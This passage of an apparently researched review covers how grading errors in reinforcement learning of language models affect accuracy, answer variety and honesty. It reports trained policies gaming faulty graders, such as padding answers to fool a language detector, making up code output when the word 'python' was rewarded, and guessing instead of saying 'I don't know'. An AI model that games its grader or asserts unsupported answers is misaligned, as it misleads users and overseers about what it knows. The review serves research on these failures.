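Wrongful rejections also tend to cluster within a group. Xin found almost no correlation between errors in the same group when the answers contained units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Clustering matters because a group loses its whole signal only if the grader rejects every correct sample. Suppose four of eight samples are correct and the grader rejects a quarter of correct answers. If the errors are independent, it rejects all four in about one group out of 256. If it instead rejects every correct answer to a quarter of the problems, one group out of four loses its signal.

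Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that false negatives slow learning. They prove that accurate rewards change the policy more per step than rewards with false negatives do, assuming, among other things, that accurate rewards raise the success rate at every step. But they measure only how far the policy moves, and a policy can move far in a bad direction, so the proof is weak evidence about the policy's final accuracy.

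### Random errors slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a grader's errors are random. They assume that the grader rejects each correct response with one fixed probability and accepts each wrong response with another. The outcome then depends mainly on a quantity called Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. J is TPR minus FPR, so a perfect grader has J = 1 and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. The grader in the first example accepted half of the correct samples and none of the wrong ones, so its J was 0.5.

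Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct samples exceeds that of wrong samples by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example this is 0.5/0.43, or about 1.15, the same gap as before. If p is the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly, then in the simplest version of their model p changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

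where η is the learning rate. Every other term on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become steadily rarer.
- If J is zero, training has no consistent direction.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

When J is above zero, its size affects only the speed of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that a grader with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one to reach the same accuracy.

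Rule-based checkers in mathematics do well by this standard. They accept few wrong answers, so J is close to the share of correct answers they accept, which Huang and colleagues put between 0.78 and 0.95. But the theory applies to each problem separately. If a checker can't parse any correct form of the answer to a problem, J is zero for that problem, however good the checker is on average.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

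| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, and the collapse below zero is large. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up, because none of the noisy runs had caught up when training stopped.

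### Why false positives cost more on hard problems

Of the two runs with J = 0.3, the one whose grader made only false negatives scored 1.4 points higher. The formula J/σ, which gives the gap between correct and wrong samples, may explain the difference. Take a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time. A grader that rejects 70% of correct answers and makes no other errors accepts only 3% of all samples, so the rewards vary little and the gap is about 1.76. A grader that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones accepts 73% of all samples, and the gap is only 0.68.

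These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight, the grader with false negatives gives no reward in 78% of groups, which reduces its average gap to about 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the grader with false positives. False positives still do slightly more harm, which fits the small difference in the experiment.

On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the comparison reverses, and false negatives do more harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues cite their formulas for late training as support for the experimental result, but the formulas count against it, because they predict slower progress near the end when the grader makes false negatives. So it's reasonable to worry more about false positives when most samples are wrong, but not as a general rule. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, similarly caution that their own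 comparison of unequal error rates can't establish a general preference.

### Random errors can also cancel out

Plesner and colleagues studied how the pattern of random errors affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and flipped 10% of the test results in different ways. Flipping the results of a whole group at once gave a final score of 0.883 on 90 other problems, almost the same as the 0.884 from accurate tests. Flipping the results of individual samples gave 0.863, although that figure comes from only two runs.

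Flipping every grade in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so that group pushes the policy in the wrong direction. If this happens to 10% of groups, the other 90% outweigh them, and on average 80% of the original signal remains. Even with 20% of groups flipped, the average drop was under one point, though the uncertainty allows for a drop of nearly three. Flipping the grades of individual samples can do more harm because it changes which samples in a group score better than the others.

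Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported similar tolerance in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Qwen2.5-7B model in that paper reached 72.0% on a standard test when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. J was 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse, and something about the model clearly matters too.

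These experiments are a poor guide to how brittle reference answers affect training. A checker that can't parse 12/36 rejects it every time, but Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a group with reversed rewards in one pass would probably get correct rewards in the next.

### The policy can learn to avoid a consistent error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied grading errors that depend on what the response contains. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer. They made the grader fail in particular ways and tracked the reward it gave and the policy's real accuracy.

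In one experiment, the grader rejected every correct answer that contained `\[`, the LaTeX code that starts a displayed formula. Models trained with an accurate grader used this code often. The model trained with the faulty grader first stopped using it, then learned arithmetic as usual and ended with almost the same accuracy.

In a more extreme case, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

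False positives did much more harm. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model solved on the first attempt after 500 training steps. Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
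| Rejects correct answers that lack `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Training makes a policy less likely to repeat outputs that trigger false negatives, which lose reward, and more likely to repeat those that trigger false positives, which gain it. By about step 50 in the runs that accepted near misses, the grader passed almost every sample. The rewards within each group were then nearly all equal, and learning stalled.

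The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of a mostly sound solution, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues also trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they calculated the average advantage that an accurate grader would have given to responses containing it. Training tended to collapse when the phrase was common at the start and this average was negative. When the average was positive, accuracy usually levelled off early.

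The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. The rule against English initially rejected almost every correct answer, but the models recovered. Some false-positive rules ruined training despite a very low initial error rate. This supports DeepSeek's preference for strict matching over graders that a policy can fool, at least when the policy can write the answer another way.

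### Wrong references teach the model its own mistakes

If the reference is wrong, as when it gives 54 for 7 × 8, changing the form of a correct answer doesn't help. Rad and colleagues' J is then negative for that problem, because the grader accepts some wrong answers and no correct ones.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the answer key for 12,769 problems. An earlier study had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. But 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in that study's dataset were actually correct.

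With those removed, the model trained on wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting any answer in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

The model could easily match the wrong references because it had produced them itself. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times that of the model trained on correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell, much as accuracy did in training on the unaudited SWE-Gym tasks. The model trained on correct answers improved for about 600 steps. Since longer training reduced accuracy, the wrong references probably did more than delay learning.

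Random references did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model. The policy would rarely match a random number, but an accidental match has a large effect. When only one sample in a group of 16 is accepted, it gets an advantage of +3.87, even though its answer is almost certainly wrong.

The results for the model's own mistakes don't fit the theory as neatly. J was negative on every problem, so accuracy should have collapsed. Instead, the trained model did slightly better than the untrained one when each got a single attempt, but up to 6.1 points worse when each got several attempts and needed only one to be right. Habits that carry over from one problem to another, such as putting the answer in a box, probably hid some of the damage. Rad and colleagues' formula leaves these habits out because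 it treats each problem separately.

Zhu and Kang also tested references that people had got wrong by accident. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions for a model to turn into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. The model is rewarded if its query returns the same result as the reference query, so a wrong reference can make a correct answer fail. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the original tasks than on the corrected ones. This is good evidence that ordinary mistakes in references do lasting damage, though an error rate of 62% is very high. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the damage came from rejecting correct queries and how much from rewarding wrong ones.

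### Do false negatives only delay learning?

Much of the disagreement is about how long to train before comparing results. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs had produced only 40% of the improvement from accurate grading by the end of training. If their theory is right, more training would close the gap, but this could take very long. In the theory, the share of wrong answers late in training falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, where t is the training time, and in proportion to 1/t if there are any. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth would then take a hundred times as long with false negatives, compared with ten times as long without them. A developer with a fixed training budget would therefore see the slower learning as a worse model.

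Even with unlimited training time, the KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting point balances the push from the rewards. False negatives weaken that push, so training settles closer to the starting point. Rad and colleagues derive this from their equations, but they switched the penalty off in their experiments.

Gupta and Joshi use this result to explain why random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, in a study by El Mansouri and colleagues. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the set-up probably caused some of the loss.

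The most direct evidence on natural false negatives comes from Xu and colleagues. They trained two models twice each, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with an added small language model that could overturn its rejections. The addition reduced false negatives, and both models finished with higher average scores across four tests, at 54.5% instead of 51.8% for one and 60.0% instead of 57.2% for the other.

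Most of that difference comes from one test, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard for a checker to recognise. The difference averaged only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second over the other three tests. This suggests that a typical rule-based checker causes a small loss in general ability and a larger loss on problems whose answers it often fails to recognise. But Prime Verifier also graded those three tests, so a policy that had learned the answer forms it accepts may have had an advantage there. The training problems were also chosen from those Prime Verifier was known to fail on, which would make the loss larger than usual.

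The loss also depends on whether the policy can avoid the grader's error. A policy can easily write 1/3 instead of 12/36, but it can pass a test that requires an unstated function name only by luck. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejected every answer in some field, the policy could never improve through training on that field. Even an avoidable error can leave a gap. OLMo only had to write `\[` to satisfy the grader that required it, but it was still 9 points behind after 500 steps.

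A policy can also regain its reward by giving up something the user wanted. Egashira and colleagues treat the rule against English as a delay because they measured only whether the final number was right, but a person who asked in English might object to an answer in Chinese. Similarly, on the fire-safety questions, GPT-4o tended to reject correct answers that were more detailed than the official one. A policy trained on those verdicts could learn to leave out the details, which would restore its reward but make its answers less useful.

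## Does grading against one answer make models less varied?

In theory, grading against one answer makes models less varied, because a grader that accepts only one of several correct answers pushes the policy towards that answer and away from the others. But reinforcement learning can also make a policy less varied when the grader accepts every correct answer, and existing experiments don't separate the two causes.

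### Two correct answers, one reference

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. Before training, the policy gives A 30% of the time, B 50% and wrong answers 20%. The reference is A, and the grader rejects B.

With a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

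where π₀ is the starting policy, R(y) is the reward for answer y, and b is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Differentiating with respect to each answer's probability, while keeping the total at 1, gives

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{R(y)}{b} + c$$

where c is the same for every answer. The best policy therefore weights each answer by its starting probability times exp(R(y)/b). If b is 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by about 7.4, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Rescaling the weights to add up to 100% gives these results:

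| Answer | Before training | Grader accepts only A | Grader accepts A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 30% | 76% | 36% |
| B (correct) | 50% | 17% | 60% |
| Wrong | 20% | 7% | 3% |

If the grader accepts only A, B falls from half of all responses to about one in six. If it accepts both, A and B keep their original ratio of 3 to 5. The difference is hard to see from accuracy, because the policy gives a correct answer (A or B) 93% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second.

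A weaker penalty makes the loss much larger. With b at 0.1, B would appear about once in 13,000 responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Many developers now train with no KL penalty, in which case nothing in the objective preserves B.

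The same formula suggests that grading errors reduce variety in this way only if they favour one correct answer over another. If the errors were random and the grader rejected A and B equally often, their average rewards would fall by the same amount and the ratio would stay at 3 to 5.

The example also assumes that the policy trains on this one question until it converges. On new questions, a policy can apply only the patterns that references share. Suppose the reference is an A-type answer on 70% of similar questions and a B-type answer on the rest, and the policy can't tell which to expect. The average rewards are then 0.7 and 0.3, and the formula gives A 52% and B 39%. This shift is much smaller than the one in the table, but it still favours the type of answer the dataset's writers usually chose.

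### Wording, method and substance

How much this matters depends on how A and B differ. If they are 1/3 and 12/36, the user loses almost nothing, and a consistent format may even be easier to read. The best evidence that a grader can remove a form of answer concerns wording. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting code, the models stopped using it and still learned arithmetic. The experiment didn't measure whether the models also lost ways of solving the problems.

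A final-answer checker doesn't compare methods, so it can discourage a method only indirectly. For example, a policy that works in degrees will tend to answer 45°, while one that works in radians will tend to answer π/4. If the checker rejects 45°, training also discourages working in degrees. Software tests can rule out a method more directly, for instance by requiring a function that only one design would include.

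Losing variety matters most when the lost answers differ in content. A person who asks who sang on "Gimme Shelter" may want either Merry Clayton or Lisa Fischer, and a doctor may need to consider several possible diagnoses. A policy that always gives the reference answer could be accurate by the grader's standard but omit what the user needed.

### Training a model to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to write a set of answers in one response. The reward is the number of answers in the set that match any of the accepted answers, and the whole response gets nothing if the set contains a repeat. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they compared this method with ordinary single-answer training on three tasks:

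- In DDXPlus, a medical dataset, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history and names possible diagnoses. Each case has a list of accepted diagnoses.
- In a modified version of HotPotQA, a trivia dataset, each question has one accepted answer, but the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it.
- In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, and tests accept any program that works.

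To compare the two methods, they sampled the single-answer model three times and had the other model write one set of three. Their main measure is coverage, which for K answers they define as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ is correct}]$$

Despite its name, the coverage formula gives the share of the model's answers that are correct, not the share of accepted answers that the model finds. In one medical case with nine accepted diagnoses, the model proposed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Only the last two were accepted, so its coverage is two thirds even though it missed seven diagnoses.

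| Task | Training | Coverage | Distinct answers | Tokens for three answers | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Single answer | 0.62 | 62% | 1,191 | 50% |
| Medical | Set of answers | 0.79 | 100% | 677 | 42% |
| Trivia | Single answer | 0.17 | 59% | 1,466 | 19% |
| Trivia | Set of answers | 0.27 | 100% | 544 | 19% |
| Coding | Single answer | 0.98 of 3 | 2.09 of 3 | 512 | 29% |
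| Coding | Set of answers | 1.35 of 3 | 2.98 of 3 | 235 | 49% |

For the single-answer model, the last column gives the accuracy of one answer picked at random from the three. The coding rows give counts instead of shares.

The near-perfect scores for distinct answers are unsurprising, since the reward forbids repeats within a set. A fairer comparison took 30 answers per medical case from each model, as 30 single responses from one and ten sets of three from the other. The model trained on sets averaged about eight different diagnoses per case, compared with four for the single-answer model, and more of them were correct.

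The size of the gain in coverage is uncertain. In a separate evaluation on 5,000 medical questions, coverage was 0.68 for sets of three, compared with 0.79 in the main results and 0.62 for the single-answer model. Coverage there fell from 0.78 for sets of two to 0.62 for sets of five. Longer sets contained more correct diagnoses but also more wrong ones.

Writing sets also has drawbacks. On the medical task, the first answer was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for single-answer training. In a variant that also trained the models to state their confidence, accuracy fell from 55% to 43%. A user who wants only the most likely diagnosis would be better off with the single-answer model. The method also works best when the dataset lists several accepted answers, which most datasets don't. *A²Search* (2025) describes a way to find these answers automatically by sampling many responses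 to a question and checking the evidence for each alternative. It then rewards the policy with an F1 score, so both missed and wrong answers lower the reward.

Some of the missing variety seems to have survived single-answer training. When Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer medical model for three diagnoses at once, 99% of its answers were distinct and its coverage rose from 0.62 to 0.67.

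These results are only indirect evidence about reference answers. Puri and colleagues changed the format of the response as well as the reward, and they don't specify whether the single-answer medical model could earn reward for every diagnosis on the list. The single-answer model also repeated itself on the coding task, where a strict reference can't be the cause because the tests accept any correct program. Asked for a function that tests whether two numbers have the same number of digits, it wrote essentially the same line three times, comparing the lengths of the numbers as text. The model trained on sets also produced a version that counts digits by repeated division. The repetition may have been there before training, since the comparison doesn't include the untrained model sampled in the same way.

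### Rewarding small departures from the reference

A reference-probability reward can favour the reference's exact wording over an equally good paraphrase. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, add a bonus for answers that differ slightly from the reference. Their method builds on RLPR, which rewards the policy according to the average probability it gives to the reference's tokens. After the policy has reasoned and answered, the training program calculates this average for the reference (r*) and for the policy's own answer (r). The reward is

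$$\bar{r} = \alpha\, r^* + \beta\,\Delta \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta \le \frac{r^*}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta = \max(r^* - r,\ 0)$$

with default values of 0.99 for α, 0.01 for β and 10 for γ. If r* is 0.80, the policy can earn the bonus only when the gap Δ is at most 0.08. An answer with an average of 0.75 has a gap of 0.05 and gets a bonus of 0.0005, which brings its reward to 0.7925. An answer with an average of 0.60 is too far from the reference and gets no bonus.

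The rationale is that if the policy assigns its own answer nearly as high a probability as the reference, the two probably agree. That is often plausible, but a policy may also assign about equal probabilities to a right answer and a wrong one. With the default settings, the bonus is at most a thousandth of r*, so it affects the ranking of samples only when they give the reference almost identical probabilities.

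To test for variety, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase reference answers. They checked 2,000 of the paraphrases by hand and found them all valid. They then measured the probability each policy assigned to the original and paraphrased answers during training. DARL gave higher probabilities than RLPR to the paraphrases, but also to the originals. A policy that had only become better at answering the questions could show the same pattern. Whether DARL allows more varied wording depends on how it divides probability between the originals and the paraphrases, and the test doesn't measure any other kind of variety.

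On seven tests of logic, coding and writing, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.5% with DARL and 37.0% with RLPR, but most of that advantage can't come from DARL's bonus. When the researchers switched the bonus off, their model still scored 42.4% on a logic test and 67.7% on a coding test, compared with 31.9% and 59.1% for the RLPR model. Adding the bonus raised scores by 1.5 points on the logic test, 5.5 on the coding test and 3.4 on WritingBench, a writing test.

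The writing score is weak evidence of variety. A 7-billion-parameter model grades each piece of writing for quality, so a policy that wrote nearly the same good essay every time could score as well as one that wrote many different ones. The scores may also reflect biases in the grading model that are unrelated to variety. A better test would sample several responses to each prompt and compare their ideas.

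### How narrow are current models?

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures how much of the range of valid answers ten models present to users. When asked to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list in 100 responses, most often Einstein. Across the professions in the study, all the models combined named between 2% and 24% of the people on the corresponding lists. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 others.

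In ten responses to the same prompt about a famous person, models gave an average of only 1.9 to 4 different valid names. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, added little variety. It would be strange to expect models to give every valid answer, since Wikipedia's list includes physicists few people have heard of, and Euclid's proof is a sensible first choice for a student.

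Asking for alternatives produced more varied valid answers. With ten responses per prompt, follow-up requests for someone new added a median of 83 valid names in total across the prompts, and asking for several people at once added 51. But when the researchers repeatedly asked for new names and listed the ones already given, 22% of the rounds produced no new valid name, usually because the model repeated itself. For one older model, Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid.

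Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that models can list many answers when a prompt asks for them. On 23 simple questions with fixed lists of answers, such as naming a country in North America, the best of 18 open models found 96.9% of the answers. But on 1,000 open-ended prompts, the best model reached only 23.8% of the maximum score for answers that were both good and different.

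Kirsten and colleagues don't identify what narrowed the models' answers. They tested finished models, so they couldn't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or with different graders. A request for a story about a physicist may never have had a reference answer in training. Einstein also appears far more often than most physicists in training text, which could produce the same result without any grader. The study shows that users get a narrow range of answers, and that models contain more knowledge than those answers usually include.

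### Narrowing with a correct grader

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that ordinary reinforcement learning narrows a policy even when every correct answer earns full reward. The usual objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers. If A and B are both correct, a policy that always gives B gets the same maximum score as one that divides its responses evenly between them.

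Random sampling then favours whichever answer is ahead. In a group of eight samples from the starting policy in the first example, B appears four times on average and A 2.4 times. A correct grader gives every one of these samples the same positive advantage, so B gets the larger total push. B is then more common in the next group and gains further. For a simple policy that chooses among a fixed list of answers, Lochab and colleagues calculate the expected change in the log of the ratio between B and A at each step as

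$$\eta\, A^{+} K\,(\pi_B - \pi_A)$$

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct sample, K is the group size, and π_B and π_A are the current probabilities. The change gets larger as the gap widens. An answer that has become rare can also drop out of training altogether. If its probability is 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and the policy gets no direct encouragement to give it in the rest.

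Lochab and colleagues ran a small simulation with three correct outputs, all of which earned reward. The policy still ended up giving almost only the output it had preferred at the start. When all the outputs started out equally likely, it settled on one by chance. This is clear evidence that a perfect grader doesn't guarantee variety, at least without a KL penalty, which these experiments didn't use.

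A KL penalty should help, because its ideal solution keeps A and B in their original ratio. But it doesn't make a rare answer more common relative to a popular one, and training may not reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulation with the penalty, using eight randomly generated starting models. The share of valid outputs rose from between 25% and 42% to nearly 100%, while the variety of outputs fell towards zero in all eight. These models chose each symbol according to the one before it, so they may have been too simple to represent the ideal solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the narrowing to the objective itself and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

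Researchers often measure a language model's Pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that reinforcement learning often lowers this score even as it improves accuracy on a single attempt. One likely reason is that the extra attempts become too similar. When Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to give more credit to less common correct responses, Pass@64 on the 2024 AIME rose by up to 10 percentage points, and the variety of equations in correct solutions rose by up to 45%.

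Pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so it is an imperfect measure of variety. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, avoided this problem by comparing equal numbers of correct solutions. They took 441 competition problems that two trained models had each solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, and drew eight correct solutions per model for each problem. After removing the final answers, they used a program to group solutions that shared a mathematical strategy, and checked its groupings against human labels. The model trained with ordinary GRPO used an average of 2.31 strategies per problem, while the other, trained with an extra reward for correct solutions it rarely wrote, used 2.68.

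The same rule-based checker graded both models, so the 16% difference comes from the training objective. The difference is modest, but it is in the models' methods and not just their wording. Fu and colleagues didn't report the same measure for the untrained model, so we can't tell from this result how many strategies ordinary GRPO had removed.

### How to measure the grader's share

The two explanations predict different outcomes in the example with A and B. The policy should move towards B, which was more common at the start, if the narrowing comes from sampling, and towards A, the reference, if it comes from the grader. When the reference is also the policy's most common answer at the start, both causes would move the policy towards the same answer, and examining the finished model won't show which was responsible.

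An experiment could separate them by using questions with several known correct answers and choosing one at random as the reference for each question. Researchers would train copies of the same model on the same questions with three graders:

1. One accepts every correct answer.
2. One accepts only the reference answer.
3. One rejects correct answers at random, as often as the second grader does on average.

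The third grader is necessary because rejecting correct answers also slows learning, and a policy that has learned less may have lost less variety. Fu and colleagues tried a mild version of it, rejecting 10% of correct answers at random. A small model's Pass@32 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and its average single-attempt accuracy fell from 48.4% to 47.8%. Those errors didn't favour any particular answer, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of grading against a single reference.

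The comparison should use models with the same true accuracy, and equal numbers of correct responses from each. Researchers would count different answers, methods and wordings separately, on both the training questions and new ones. The difference between the first two graders would show the total effect of using a single reference, and the difference between the second and third would show how much of that effect comes from favouring one answer. Researchers could then ask each model for alternatives to find out whether it can still produce the missing answers.

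## Does it make models less honest?

Grading that gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know" teaches models to guess, and several experiments confirm this. But this guessing occurs even when the grader never rejects a correct answer, so reference-answer brittleness isn't the cause. A wrong reference can also lead a model to give an answer that its own working contradicts, though the evidence is mainly cases that one developer noticed during training. Brittle graders might also teach a model to predict which answer the grader will accept instead of working out what is true, but so far this is mostly an inference.

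Adapting to a grader isn't dishonest in itself. A policy still gives the same answer if it learns to write 1/3 instead of 12/36, or stops using a formatting code the grader rejects. Honesty becomes a concern when a model asserts something its reasoning contradicts, or overstates its certainty or how much work it has finished.

### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a policy has an answer that is correct with probability p. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer, takes away c for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". The average reward for answering is

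$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

This is above zero, and so better than "I don't know", only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If the penalty is 1 point, the policy should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the question itself, as some human exams do. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They also prove that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed, including SWE-bench, graded this way.

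To show a model guessing, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such errors arise before any reinforcement learning, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They claim that right-or-wrong grading in later training gives the model no reason to stop guessing. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, and other researchers have tested it by training models.

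### How "I don't know" disappears

Under GRPO, right-or-wrong grading discourages "I don't know" whenever a group contains a correct answer, and never favours it over a wrong one. Suppose one of eight samples is correct, two say "I don't know" and five are wrong. With rewards of 1 for the correct sample and 0 for the rest, the correct sample gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven each get −0.38. If wrong answers instead get a reward of −1, the two "I don't know" samples each get +0.71 and the five wrong ones each get −0.71.

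In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a model grader and tested it with and without web pages to consult. The table shows the share of questions with each outcome.

| Setting | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No web pages | None (before training) | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
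| No web pages | Right or wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No web pages | Wrong answers cost 1 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| With web pages | None (before training) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With web pages | Right or wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With web pages | Wrong answers cost 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Right-or-wrong training almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, both with and without web pages. Without web pages, correct answers rose by less than 3 points and wrong ones by nearly 13. With web pages, wrong answers became slightly less common because the model had learned to find more of the right ones. So this training doesn't always produce more false statements.

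Penalising wrong answers halved them in the setting with web pages, but also lowered accuracy by about 4 points. This is strong evidence that the reward causes the guessing, because the two trained models differ only in how the reward treats a response that declines to answer.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports a similar loss on unanswerable questions. Its researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unsolvable, for example by replacing "the set {1, 2, 3, ..., 2015}" with "the set of some positive integers". They trained four models on ordinary problems and told them to reply "I don't know" in the answer box if they didn't know. On a separate set of 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three models gave it 1% of the time or less.

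These refusal rates may be too low, because the researchers counted a refusal only if the box contained those exact words. A model that explained which fact was missing and wrote "cannot be determined" would have counted as making up an answer. This measure of honesty is brittle too, and training on ordinary answers could have made other wordings more common.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the refusal rate to between 79% and 85% for three of the models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by a few points, and by up to 10 on one small test. The refusal rate on a set of unanswerable factual questions also rose, to as much as 99%. But the ordinary questions in the evaluation were all mathematical,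 so it didn't test whether the models also refused factual questions they could have answered.

The remedy can also introduce wrong references. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems, about 13% were not validly unanswerable. If such a problem still has a solution, training rewards the policy for answering "I don't know" and gives no reward for the correct answer.

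### What happens to stated confidence

A model can also be honest by giving its best guess and saying how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, again with some of the necessary paragraphs removed, and graded answers by exact string match. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right.

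| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
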